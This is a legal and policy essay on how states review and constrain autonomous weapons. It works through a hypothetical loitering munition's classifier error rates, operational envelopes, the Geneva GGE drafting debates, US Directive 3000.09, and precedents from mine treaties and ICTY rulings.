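When lawyers review a rifle, they study the bullet and the wounds it makes, and leave the choice of target to the soldier. They can do this because commanders usually apply the rules on distinction and proportionality in the field, case by case. The reviewer mainly asks whether lawful use is possible in some foreseeable situations. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of the soldier's job, so the reviewer has to examine how well it does that part, and performance data become legal evidence. For example, the hunter's 2% error rate with excavators bears on whether anyone can direct the weapon at a military objective.

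The ICRC divides this performance into four parts: whether the target profile meets the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects the features in the profile, how reliably the software and fuse respond, and how accurately the weapon strikes. Engineers can measure the last three, but the first is a legal question. A classifier could recognise pickup trucks without error and still be a poor way to choose targets, because most pickup trucks are civilian.

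The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable to the reviewer as well as to its user. It cites a 2021 paper in which the chair of the Geneva group called for reviewers to fully understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations and to have "sufficient confidence about its effects". Buchan worries that if nobody can explain an AI system's good test results, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". As with the opaque but well-tested classifier, that seems too harsh where the tests match the conditions of use. But Buchan notes that incomplete or biased training data can make a system behave unpredictably in new surroundings.

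According to Buchan, technical experts must convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If a person then had to choose each target, the weapon would no longer be autonomous. If none of these restrictions is possible or adequate, the reviewer may refuse approval.

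Buchan also describes a case where conditions follow directly from test data. An unmanned ground vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather. It does much worse at high speed, on unstable terrain and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only where it can comply with the principle of distinction. This list is hard to write because speed, terrain and weather, with two settings each, make eight combinations, and the results cover only two. For example, they don't show how accurate the vehicle is at low speed on stable terrain in bad weather. A cautious reviewer would approve only the combination in which the vehicle did well, at least until engineers have tested the others.

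### When is a new review due?

An approval applies to the weapon as it was when the reviewer examined it. The ICRC's 2006 guide calls for another review if someone modifies the weapon, including in the field, or if new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. An unchanged weapon may also need another review if the state that owns it joins a treaty that could affect its legality. If the Geneva talks produce a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, its parties may have to re-examine systems they have already approved.

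When a weapon depends on software, it is hard to decide which changes require a new review. Buchan proposes that only a "material change" should. Software that passively defends a state's own networks would need a new review if programmers modified it to pursue attackers into their networks. A drone would not need one if engineers made it smaller and lighter to save fuel, because its functions would remain materially the same. On this basis, Buchan rejects the continuous review throughout a weapon's life that some states and scholars favour. Australia's 2024 guide, for example, extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception through acquisition and into service.

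Buchan's test works well for the lighter drone, but it is less clear how to apply it to a retrained classifier. Suppose engineers want the hunter to work in winter, so they add 10,000 pictures of snow-covered vehicles to its training data. They don't change the sensors or the warhead. The new classifier recognises launchers in snow, but on dry ground it now mistakes 6% of excavators for launchers, up from 2%. The engineers couldn't have predicted this from the size of the update. They find out only by repeating the old tests, whose results are much of the evidence for a review anyway. A state that takes the "material change" test seriously therefore has to keep testing after each retraining, so its practice may end up quite close to Australia's, differing only in how often a lawyer has to sign off.

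Small updates can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the excavator error by 0.3 percentage points take it from 2% to 5%, though no single one looks material. To catch this, engineers should compare each version with the one the reviewer last approved, not the previous one.

Weapons that learn in the field are even harder to review. The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review if a change in a system's functioning, for example through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets. If the hunter adjusted its own classifier in flight, it might need a new review before the flight ended, and no lawyer could carry that out. The simplest solution is for engineers to freeze the classifier before launch and retrain it only at base. Alternatively, the reviewer could approve a range within which the weapon may adapt, provided there is evidence that its behaviour stays acceptable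 throughout that range. Engineers could probably supply this evidence for wind correction, but it is much harder to see how they could for target recognition.

### The clause on reviews in Geneva

The expert group in Geneva had a smaller version of the same argument. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed legal reviews among the things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected in March that reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36. A few participants made a similar complaint, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

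By 2 September the draft used "must", tied the duty to each state's obligations under international law, and repeated the wording of Article 36. The United States rejected "must" and preferred the wording the group had earlier negotiated for one of its guiding principles, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session. Türkiye, which is not party to the protocol, wanted "should" and asked the chair to remove the words taken from Article 36. In the afternoon Ukraine's delegate said the paragraph would not impose Article 36 on states outside the protocol. Türkiye's closing statement in the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows that "must" was still in the paragraph.

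A second clause covered modified weapons. In December it applied to changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September, "significant" had become "substantial". The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep "substantial" so that minor amendments would not automatically lead to a review, while Mexico and Belgium had concerns about it. The British delegate suggested "material" because it is more familiar to legal reviewers, and Mozambique also thought "material effect" would be clearer, according to the United Nations transcript.

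The choice of adjective could matter, because "substantial" suggests a large change, whereas "material" suggests one that bears on the decision. A rise in the hunter's excavator error from 2% to 3% is small, but it is material if the reviewer would have set different conditions at 3%. A complete rewrite of the landing software might be a large change but have no bearing on targets. "Material" therefore fits the purpose of a review better. But none of the adjectives has a numerical threshold, and lawyers don't always distinguish them. Buchan, for instance, explains "significant changes" as material ones.

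The United States wanted to delete this second clause or replace it with one covering modifications that could make the weapon's use unlawful in all circumstances, or could "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". The test would then be how a change affects the weapon's legality, rather than how it affects the machine's behaviour. An army could skip many reviews of harmless changes, but somebody would have to make a preliminary legal judgement about each change to decide whether it needed a full review. Doubtful cases would still go to the reviewer, because the replacement covers any change that "could" have these legal effects.

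Russia also favoured deletion, arguing that a legal review already includes the review of modifications. Ukraine disagreed because one clause dealt with new weapons and the other with existing ones, and it called the second an important safeguard against misuse. Pakistan's delegate thought reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind. When the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, Peru said it was particularly important to keep the draft's provisions on legal reviews, including reviews of modified systems, according to the United Nations transcript.

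### How much can reviews achieve?

Even a well-drafted clause would depend on states to carry out the reviews, and most apparently don't. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, while the protocol has about 170 parties. Other states may conduct reviews without publicizing it. Ukraine's delegate said in Geneva that some parties to the protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones.

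Outsiders rarely see the results of a review, because governments usually classify them to protect military secrets. The ICRC accepts that states need not publish their findings, although parties to the protocol must tell one another about their procedures if asked. If a strike goes wrong and a government says that its forces used the weapon as approved, outsiders cannot compare the strike with the approval. Britain thought the Geneva clause on reviews was valuable mainly because it encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, which could build confidence in the standards that different states apply. Such exchanges would help outsiders judge a state's procedure, but not a particular approval.

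Reviews also lack a common standard. Article 36 does not prescribe a method, and states disagree about the law reviewers must apply. Two honest lawyers in different countries could easily reach different conclusions from the same test results on the hunter if one thinks an attack begins at activation and the other thinks it begins when a vehicle triggers the munition.

Defenders of reviews reply that a reviewer can attach conditions to an approval, which can keep a weapon out of places where it performs badly long before any treaty does. Buchan sees reviews as a two-way process that can show commanders how to use complex technology lawfully. This is a good answer to the complaint that reviews are a formality, provided that the conditions bind someone. A restriction in the rules of engagement is binding, but Buchan's "checklist of considerations" and the "employment considerations" that Australian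 reviewers can attach to an approval may not be.

The reply doesn't apply to states that don't conduct reviews. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it wants in a treaty. But it also thinks reviews can't replace international rules, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

### An approval for the air-defence hunter

A short approval for the hunter might read as follows.

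> International law does not prohibit this munition in all circumstances. Commanders may use it under the following conditions, which form part of the rules of engagement. (1) This approval covers classifier version 3 and the current heat threshold, for use against one type of tracked air-defence launcher in open country. (2) In summer and autumn tests, the munition mistook 2% of civilian excavators for launchers. Engineers have not tested it over snow, and commanders must not use it there. (3) Each munition may search at most 20 km by 20 km for at most two hours, and may strike once. (4) Before launch, the commander must have good reason to believe that no civilians are in the area, and must check recent maps and images for building sites and quarries, which the munition cannot do. (5) While the radio link holds, an operator must watch and must cancel the attack if the target appears to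 be civilian or the crew appears to be surrendering. (6) The classifier must not change in flight. Engineers must send any retrained version, new threshold or new target type to the reviewer, with test results, before anyone uses it. (7) Units must report every strike on anything other than a launcher. The reviewer will reopen this approval if the munition mistakes more than 2% of excavators for launchers in service, or if an object missing from the test report triggers a strike.

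The approval doesn't mention launchers that the commander's own side has captured. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", so mistaken strikes on friendly troops are mainly a matter for the army's safety staff.

The conditions have different origins. The fourth largely spells out precautions that the law already requires of any attacker. The ban on use over snow comes from a lack of evidence. If a commander ignores it and the munition destroys an enemy launcher on a snowfield with no civilians for miles, the commander has disobeyed the rules of engagement but may not have broken the law on attacks. If the radio link is lost and an excavator arrives in the second hour, the munition might destroy it even though the commander followed all seven conditions. That strike would fall within the approved use, and the reviewer knew from the test report that it could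 happen.

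## How is the operational envelope set, and what should happen at its edge?

An operational envelope is the set of targets, places, times, environments and numbers of engagements for which people have tested, approved and authorised a weapon. The conditions in the hunter's approval, such as open country, no snow and at most two hours, describe part of its envelope. Setting the envelope is a way of choosing targets in advance. Sari (2026) argues that target selection happens in several stages, with the operator and the system each narrowing the pool of candidates. By marking a 20 km square and a two-hour window, the commander excludes every vehicle outside them before the munition takes off.

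### The dimensions of an envelope

An envelope has at least eight dimensions. Commanders and engineers can set four directly: the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Commanders mostly have to forecast the other four, which are the presence of civilians, the weather and terrain, the state of communications, and the enemy's countermeasures. They can sometimes change these too. The ICRC, for example, mentions barriers that keep civilians out of an area where an autonomous weapon is active.

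An army can often make up for a weakness in one dimension by tightening another. The US Army designed a missile to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of targets that operators had chosen. Each submunition could then search for an armoured vehicle and attack it without human intervention, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. A submunition released over a tank column is unlikely to encounter a bus, so its target profile can be cruder than that of a munition that roams over farmland. The effects of limits on area and time also multiply. The hunter's square and search time give it 800 square-kilometre-hours in which to encounter something unexpected. If the commander halves the sides of the square and the search time, that falls to 100.

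Engineers who build self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. When a car reaches the edge of its domain, it either alerts a person to take over or stops safely.

The comparison with self-driving cars is useful but limited, because an enemy studies the weapon and tries to push it out of its envelope with decoys, jamming and camouflage. A condition that came up in 1% of tests may therefore come up on every flight once the enemy notices that it defeats the weapon. The enemy can also exploit the safe response. If a munition aborts its attack whenever it loses satellite navigation, a jammer protects every target within its range. Testing is also harder, because an army can't rehearse over the enemy's territory the way a car company can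 send its cars down the same streets for months with a safety driver on board.

### Four envelopes for one weapon

A weapon has four operational envelopes. The tested envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers have measured its performance, and the approved envelope is the range in which the reviewer has allowed its use. The authorised envelope is the range covered by the commander's order for a particular mission, and the fourth is the range of conditions the weapon actually meets. Ideally, each lies within the one before it, so that the reviewer approves only what engineers have tested, the commander authorises only what the reviewer approved, and the weapon meets only what the commander authorised. However, any of them can extend beyond one that should contain it.

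| Gap | What has gone wrong | Example with the hunter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved but not tested | The reviewer relied on an assumption instead of evidence | The approval covers all open country, but engineers tested the munition only over farmland |
| Authorised but not approved | The commander exceeded the approval | The commander orders a flight over snow |
| Authorised but not tested | The commander has no performance figures for the mission, even if the approval allows it | The commander orders a search of a stony desert |
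| Met but not authorised | A fault or a change on the ground has overtaken the order | Jamming carries the munition 2 km outside the square |
| Met but not approved | The weapon is in conditions the reviewer ruled out, perhaps without anyone choosing this | Snow starts to fall after launch |
| Met but not tested | The measured error rates no longer apply | The enemy has fitted excavators with metal panels |

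One strike can involve several of these gaps. If the hunter strikes a boulder in the desert, it has met conditions that nobody tested, but the first mistake may have been the approval. Investigators can work back from the battlefield to the test range and look for the first place where one set of conditions no longer fit inside the next.

A gap doesn't prove that the strike had a bad result, as the case of the launcher on the snowfield shows, and a strike inside all four envelopes can still destroy an excavator.

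### The limits on offer in Geneva

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and imposes limits on all the others. The expert group's rolling text of December 2025 covers many of the same kinds of limit, but less strictly.

| Dimension | ICRC | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Military objectives by nature only, and no weapons that target people | Limits on types of target; use only against "military objects" |
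| Area, time and scale | Limits on geographic scope, duration and scale | Limits on geographic scope, duration and number of engagements; a defined perimeter |
| Civilians | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Measures to minimise the likelihood of harm to them |
| Stopping | Human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation; self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation |
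| Legal force | Binding | "Should" |

Neither list contains numbers, which is sensible because a two-hour limit may be cautious over an empty desert but reckless beside a motorway. The general idea of such limits is not very controversial. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes the adoption of the group's report, which already called on states to limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale where necessary.

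The largest difference concerns civilians. The ICRC's limit covers civilian objects as well as people, and few 400-square-kilometre areas on land contain no barn, road or power line that counts as one. Read literally, the limit would confine the hunter to desert or make the commander shrink the square drastically. The December text would let the commander keep the square and take steps to reduce the risk to civilians. Its "and/or" also appears to permit a weapon that nobody can stop, as long as it eventually destroys or disarms itself.

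The group's chair said the final report of September 2026 requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. The July draft had set out four such measures in paragraph 36, and the ICRC had urged governments to keep their detail. Türkiye's statement in the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows that paragraph 36(d) still dealt with mission parameters hours before the group adopted the report. Türkiye understood it to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorised. On this reading, the hunter may fly around a jammer on its own but may not decide to search a larger square. Neither the chair's description nor Türkiye's statement shows how many of the December limits kept their wording.

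Governments may have to argue about all of them again. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the instrument the November Review Conference told states to elaborate has "no clear content".

### Should targets have to be military by nature?

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, because the legal status of these targets probably won't change between the weapon's activation and its strike.

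The ICRC reads the December text as containing this restriction, but the wording was "military objects", which is not the usual legal term, and a government could take it to include a hotel that troops are using. The restriction was gone by July. The ICRC proposed restoring it in plain terms, along with a ban on weapons that people trigger or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post from after the Review Conference, renews the call for a ban on anti-personnel weapons.

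Opponents can point out that the law of war lets soldiers attack objects that are military by use, and that many armed groups fight from ordinary pickup trucks. The restriction would take away a lawful option from an army facing such groups. The ICRC accepts that some of its proposals go beyond existing law. It can also reply that the restriction limits armies less than it seems to, because a commander who knows that troops are in a particular hotel can still fire a guided missile at it.

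A tighter time limit can also reduce the risk that a target's status changes after activation. Suppose an army returns 10% of its borrowed buses to civilian service every hour. A bus that carries soldiers when the commander activates the weapon has a 19% chance of being civilian two hours later, but only about a 0.35% chance two minutes later. If status changes were the only concern, a two-minute window would be a reasonable alternative to a ban on such targets.

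But a short window doesn't address the problem of civilian look-alikes, such as the trucks in the ICRC's earlier example. Few civilian objects match the profile of a tank. This is the better argument for the restriction, and it is strongest where civilian traffic is heavy.

Attackers must direct a weapon at a "specific military objective". SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that some read this phrase as covering a whole class of targets, while others dispute that reading. If the narrower reading is right, an order to strike any tank in the area could fail this requirement even though every tank is a military objective.

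### Two American rules

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense regulates them through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which contains one rule about the limits of a mission and another about the limits of an approval.

Under the mission rule, testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other environmental and operational constraints, consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before it continues. Before formal development of a weapon that needs senior approval, three top officials must also verify that the design meets this requirement.

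The rule sets the boundary by the commander's intent rather than the reviewer's approval. If a commander sets the hunter's timer to three hours, the munition can comply with the mission rule while exceeding the two-hour limit in its approval. A separate provision covers this case by requiring senior commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval.

A weapon with no radio link cannot ask its operator for input, so the mission rule leaves it only the option to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, people expect autonomous weapons to be useful where communications are degraded or denied.

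The approval rule covers modified versions of a weapon that has passed senior review. A modified version needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval. A version of the hunter meant for cities could therefore need a new review even if its classifier were unchanged.

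The rule's effect depends on how broadly officials worded the original approval. If they approved the hunter for use against one launcher in open country, a version that targets tanks is clearly outside the approval, but it may be covered if they approved use against "armoured vehicles".

The rule is less clear when only the enemy changes. If the hunter stays the same but the enemy starts using heated decoys, the rule may not require a new senior review, because it refers to modified versions. Other parts of the directive require monitoring for changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use, and further testing where those changes call for it. The army would have to notice the decoys and retest the munition, but the officials who approved it might never see the results.

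Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or manned bases against incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review. An American version of the naval gun on the barracks roof might therefore need no senior approval at sea or in town, although it would still need a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but that waiver does not cover the general rule on stopping or asking.

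### How can a weapon tell that it has left its envelope?

Time is the easiest limit to enforce, because the weapon needs only a clock. A limit on position is fairly easy to enforce until the enemy jams satellite navigation. Suppose the hunter then relies on motion sensors, and its position estimate drifts by up to 1 km an hour. After two hours it could be 2 km from its estimated position. To guarantee that it stays inside the square, it would have to keep its estimated position at least 2 km from every edge, which leaves a 16 km by 16 km square, or 64% of the original area.

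A munition can easily count its own strikes, but a group may be unable to keep a shared count. If ten munitions share a limit of three strikes, each needs a link to the others so that it stops when the group reaches the limit. Without these links, the commander has to choose before launch which three can strike, and use the rest only as scouts.

Unfamiliar scenes are much harder. A classifier that sorts images into "launcher" and "other" gives one of those answers to every image, including images unlike any in its training data. It may give the wrong answer with a high score, because the score doesn't measure how familiar the image is.

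Engineers have partial remedies. A thermometer and a light sensor can warn of snow or dusk. Software can compare an image's features with those of the training images and flag the image if they differ greatly. Engineers can also train several classifiers separately and program the munition not to attack when they disagree, though classifiers trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake. None of this helps much against a good decoy, because the enemy built it to look like the targets in the training images.

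False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one scene in 100 is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 scenes, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. Crews will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive. The 90% figure is also optimistic, because engineers can measure it only on the unfamiliar scenes they thought to include.

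### Stop, ask or self-destruct?

Stopping is usually the safest response for a weapon that searches for targets. If it does not strike, the target launcher survives and the aircraft may have to wait. For a ship's defensive gun, stopping can be fatal, because the missile it was tracking may hit the ship. A designer who makes "hold fire" the default for every weapon therefore shifts the risk to the crew instead of removing it.

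Asking an operator to confirm a target brings human judgement back, but it takes time and a working link. If the munition's dive lasts ten seconds, and the operator needs seven to receive the picture, recognise a civilian vehicle and cancel the attack, the munition has to send its request in the first three. The operator also needs enough information to answer. If the request shows a grey shape without warning that the classifier was not trained on images of snow, the operator may approve the target with little judgement.

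Self-destruction instead deals with what happens to an armed weapon after it has stopped. It prevents a farmer from finding the munition in a field and the enemy from recovering its software, but the explosion and debris can hurt anyone below. Disarming and landing, as the hunter does after two hours, avoids the explosion but leaves the enemy something to study. The better choice depends on the place, so a commander might want self-destruction over the sea and disarming and landing over farmland.

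### The hunter at each boundary

Suppose the hunter is searching dry farmland at dawn in autumn. The link works, there are no civilians, and an enemy launcher is in the square. A strike on the launcher would be inside all four envelopes. The cases that follow change one condition at a time.

- **Target type.** The munition finds an enemy howitzer with a similar hull and an engine just as warm. It can't detect the boundary, since the match is its only test. The howitzer is a military objective, but neither the reviewer nor the commander chose it, and the unit must report the strike.
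- **Area.** The munition is inside the square but sees a launcher 200 metres outside it. It should not dive. The limit has to apply to the place where the warhead will land, not just to the aircraft's position.
- **Duration.** It finds the launcher five seconds before the two hours end. A ten-second dive would finish too late, so it should disarm and land.
- **Number of engagements.** One munition can't strike twice. If the commander launches three to make sure, each stays within its own limit, but together they may destroy three vehicles when the order called for one.
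- **Civilians.** A construction convoy drives in. The munition has no test for civilians, so the operator has to notice the convoy and cancel any dive on it.
- **Weather.** Snow begins to fall 40 minutes after launch. The approval rules out use over snow, but the specification has no rule that makes the munition stop. If it continues, it is working exactly as specified in conditions that the reviewer prohibited. The remedy is to add a rule to the specification, because there is no broken part to repair.
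- **Communications.** The link fails. The munition is still within its specification and approval, since the operator has to watch only while the link holds. But nobody can now cancel a strike if the convoy arrives or the snow starts. A cautious reviewer could require it to land 20 minutes after losing contact, at the price of letting a jammer end the mission.
- **Countermeasures.** The enemy fits an excavator with panels that imitate a launcher. The munition sees a familiar shape and a warm engine, and dives. Before the first such strike, the army might fairly call the trick unexpected. Once it has found the panels in the wreckage, a commander who launches another hunter against the same enemy knows that the test results no longer describe the mission.

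## How much error does the law of war tolerate?

International humanitarian law sets no general limit on how often a weapon may hit the wrong thing. Its rules on attacks use words such as "feasible" and "excessive" rather than percentages. But governments have regulated the failures of particular weapons since 1907, sometimes with exact numbers. Judges at a war crimes tribunal have also twice decided what inaccurate fire proves.

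### Mines that must stop working

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII forbids states from laying unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target. All three rules deal with weapons that stay live outside the situation their user planned for.

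Hague Convention VIII of 1907 sets no acceptable failure rate. Read literally, it bans using any type of torpedo that stays live after a miss, even if this happens only once in 1,000 shots, and no manufacturer could guarantee that it would never happen. Governments gave themselves leeway in other ways. Those without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the convention applied to a war only if every belligerent had joined it. The legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced customary law on sea mines.

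*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's rules on landmines, sets numerical limits on failure for anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs out, so that at most one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails 10% of the time, the backup can fail at most 1% of the time.

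The protocol lets armies make up for unreliable mines by controlling the surroundings. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need not meet these limits if they are in a marked and fenced area that troops monitor and later clear. Scattered anti-vehicle mines have no numerical limit, and need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". States could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. The CCW's later protocol on explosive remnants of war is weaker still because its technical annex is not legally binding, according to GICHD's *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008).

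The percentages limit how long mines stay dangerous, not whom they kill. If a child steps on a scattered mine on the tenth day, the mine kills the child because it works. The protocol deals with that danger through a ban on indiscriminate use and a duty to take feasible precautions, neither of which has a number. Many governments later went further and banned anti-personnel mines altogether in a 1997 treaty. Five of its parties have recently filed to leave, citing national security and military necessity, according to Tollefsen and Evans, in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*

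### A design test for cluster munitions

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but it exempts some that use sensors to find their targets. To qualify, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons, so the convention exempts some autonomous weapons partly because they pick out individual targets.

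Officials can check most of these features by counting parts and weighing them. But the convention doesn't specify how often the self-destruction mechanism may fail, or how often the sensor must find the right object. A submunition that engaged a single object could pass the test even if it always engaged the wrong one. It would still have to pass a weapons review and comply with the general rules on attacks.

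### The rockets fired at Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to judge a weapon's inaccuracy when no treaty set a numerical limit. In May 1995 Milan Martić, president of a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia, responded to a Croatian offensive by ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb. The rockets killed seven people and injured 214.

Milan Martić's forces used the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket designed mainly to attack soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket released 288 bomblets over about two hectares. The crews fired from close to the maximum range of 50 km, at which a rocket could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. The defence pointed out that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry and an airport. In its trial judgment, the ICTY (2007) held that their presence was irrelevant because the Orkan, at that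 range, was "incapable of hitting specific targets".

A rough calculation supports this. A rocket might have burst anywhere within an area of more than 3 square kilometres, or about 300 hectares. If the bursts were spread evenly, a given spot would have had less than a 1% chance of lying under any one rocket's bomblets. The chance would have been somewhat higher near the aiming point, where shots cluster.

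The judges inferred from the weapon's inaccuracy that Martić had deliberately attacked civilians. Someone who fires rockets into a city knowing that nearly all of them will miss can't plausibly call the misses accidents, even if he didn't want one to land on a tram stop. The judges found that those involved knew the rockets' effects by 2 May, and that news coverage had removed any doubt before the second attack on 3 May.

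Martić appealed, citing a memorandum by United Nations observers that gave a much smaller typical spread of 180 by 165 metres. The ICTY (2008) noted that the memorandum did not explain this figure, and said that even such a spread would hardly make the trial court's finding unreasonable. The appeals judges asked only whether a reasonable court could have reached the finding, and they limited their conclusion to "the circumstances of the case", so the ruling doesn't mean that a spread of 180 metres is always too much. Firing the same rocket at a tank column in open country might have been lawful.

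### The 200-metre standard

The tribunal's other case concerned Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. The trial judges tried to infer the gunners' targets from where the shells landed. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a military target, they assumed the gunners had aimed at it. They treated every impact farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They found the shelling indiscriminate largely on this basis, and in 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

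The appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard, according to the ICTY's summary. No witness had suggested the figure, and the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it (ICTY, 2012). One expert had estimated errors of up to 55 metres in range for a gun 14.5 km away, plus 18 to 60 metres for each outside factor, such as wind. Gotovina's artillery chief had given 70 to 75 metres for a different gun at 26 km. Andrew Leslie, a UN officer with long artillery experience, thought a first shot within 400 metres of the target was acceptable. The trial judges had also used one figure for all four towns, although firing distances differed by up to 8 km and some of the weapons were less accurate rocket launchers.

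Without an established margin of error, the majority could not rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. It found the remaining evidence too weak and acquitted Gotovina, with two judges dissenting. The judges expressly took no position on which margins of error would be lawful.

*ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, Voudouri's set of extracts for students, includes Gotovina's argument that negligence or malfunctioning weapons could also explain the distant impacts. The appeals judges did not need to decide this point, but the argument is reasonable because a single crater looks much the same whether the cause was a faulty shell, ordinary scatter or a gunner aiming at houses.

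A distance standard would be no use for judging an autonomous weapon that accurately hits the wrong vehicle. Investigators would need to know how often the weapon confuses that kind of vehicle with its intended target in similar light and terrain. The Gotovina appeal suggests that a court would want evidence for those conditions and would not accept one round figure for every battlefield.

The two cases also give armies a reason not to measure their weapons' errors, because an army that never does so may be harder to prosecute. Experts could show how inaccurate Martić's rockets were, which helped to convict him, whereas Gotovina was acquitted partly because nobody had established how inaccurate his guns were. Not knowing a weapon's errors doesn't make a launch lawful, however. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what might trigger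 it.

### Expected but unwanted

A government that buys 10,000 mines built to the protocol's limits can expect up to 1,000 of them to fail to self-destruct on time. Each failure is a malfunction the government doesn't want, but it knowingly accepted the failures as a group when it bought the mines.

The same is true of errors in which nothing breaks. The air-defence hunter, for example, mistakes 2% of excavators for launchers. Nobody wants it to destroy an excavator, but such a strike is expected behaviour rather than a malfunction, because the reviewer knew the error rate when approving the munition.

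A strike is unexpected if it belongs to a pattern that the army did not accept, such as an error rate much higher than the accepted one, or the weapon mistaking a type of vehicle that the test report did not mention for a target. One wrong strike is rarely enough to tell which of these has happened. Accepting an error rate also does not make it lawful, as Martić's conviction shows.

### Why the same weapon can be acceptable in one place and not in another

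The consequences of an error rate depend heavily on where an army uses the weapon. The hunter's 2% rate applies to excavators, which resemble launchers more than most vehicles do. Suppose the hunter accepts 95% of real launchers and 1% of all civilian lookalikes, meaning machines of roughly the right size with a warm engine. Over a week, an army's hunters inspect ten launchers and 1,000 lookalikes, once each. On average they accept 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 launchers and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lookalikes. About half of the targets they accept are therefore civilian machines, even though they reject 99% of lookalikes.

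For *T* targets, *L* lookalikes, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the wrong share calculated from expected numbers is *fL* / (*fL* + *dT*). The table applies this formula to four cases, each with ten launchers.

| Place | Lookalikes | False-alarm rate | Launchers accepted | Lookalikes accepted | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmland | 1,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
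| Farmland, better classifier | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Edge of a city, better classifier | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Desert, original classifier | 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

A tenfold improvement in the classifier helps a lot on farmland, but the army loses that gain if it moves the hunters to the edge of a city with ten times as many lookalikes. The original classifier does far better in the desert than the improved one near the city. To reduce the share of accepted targets that are wrong near the city to 5%, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 20,000, which would be hard to demonstrate in tests. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would only reduce that share from 51% to 50%. If the enemy withdraws its launchers, every target the hunters accept will be wrong, however good the classifier is.

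The table suggests why the civilian condition in the hunter's approval matters so much. Moving the hunter from farmland with 1,000 lookalikes to desert with ten prevents more wrong dives than using the better classifier. An operator who cancels nine in ten wrong dives has the same effect as a tenfold cut in false alarms, but only while the radio link holds.

Proportionality depends on the expected harm, and the share of wrong strikes is not itself a legal test. Suppose each wrong strike kills two civilians on average. With the better classifier, the commander should expect two civilian deaths on farmland and 20 near the city, for the same 9.5 launchers. The commander could defend the strikes on farmland as proportionate but not those near the city.

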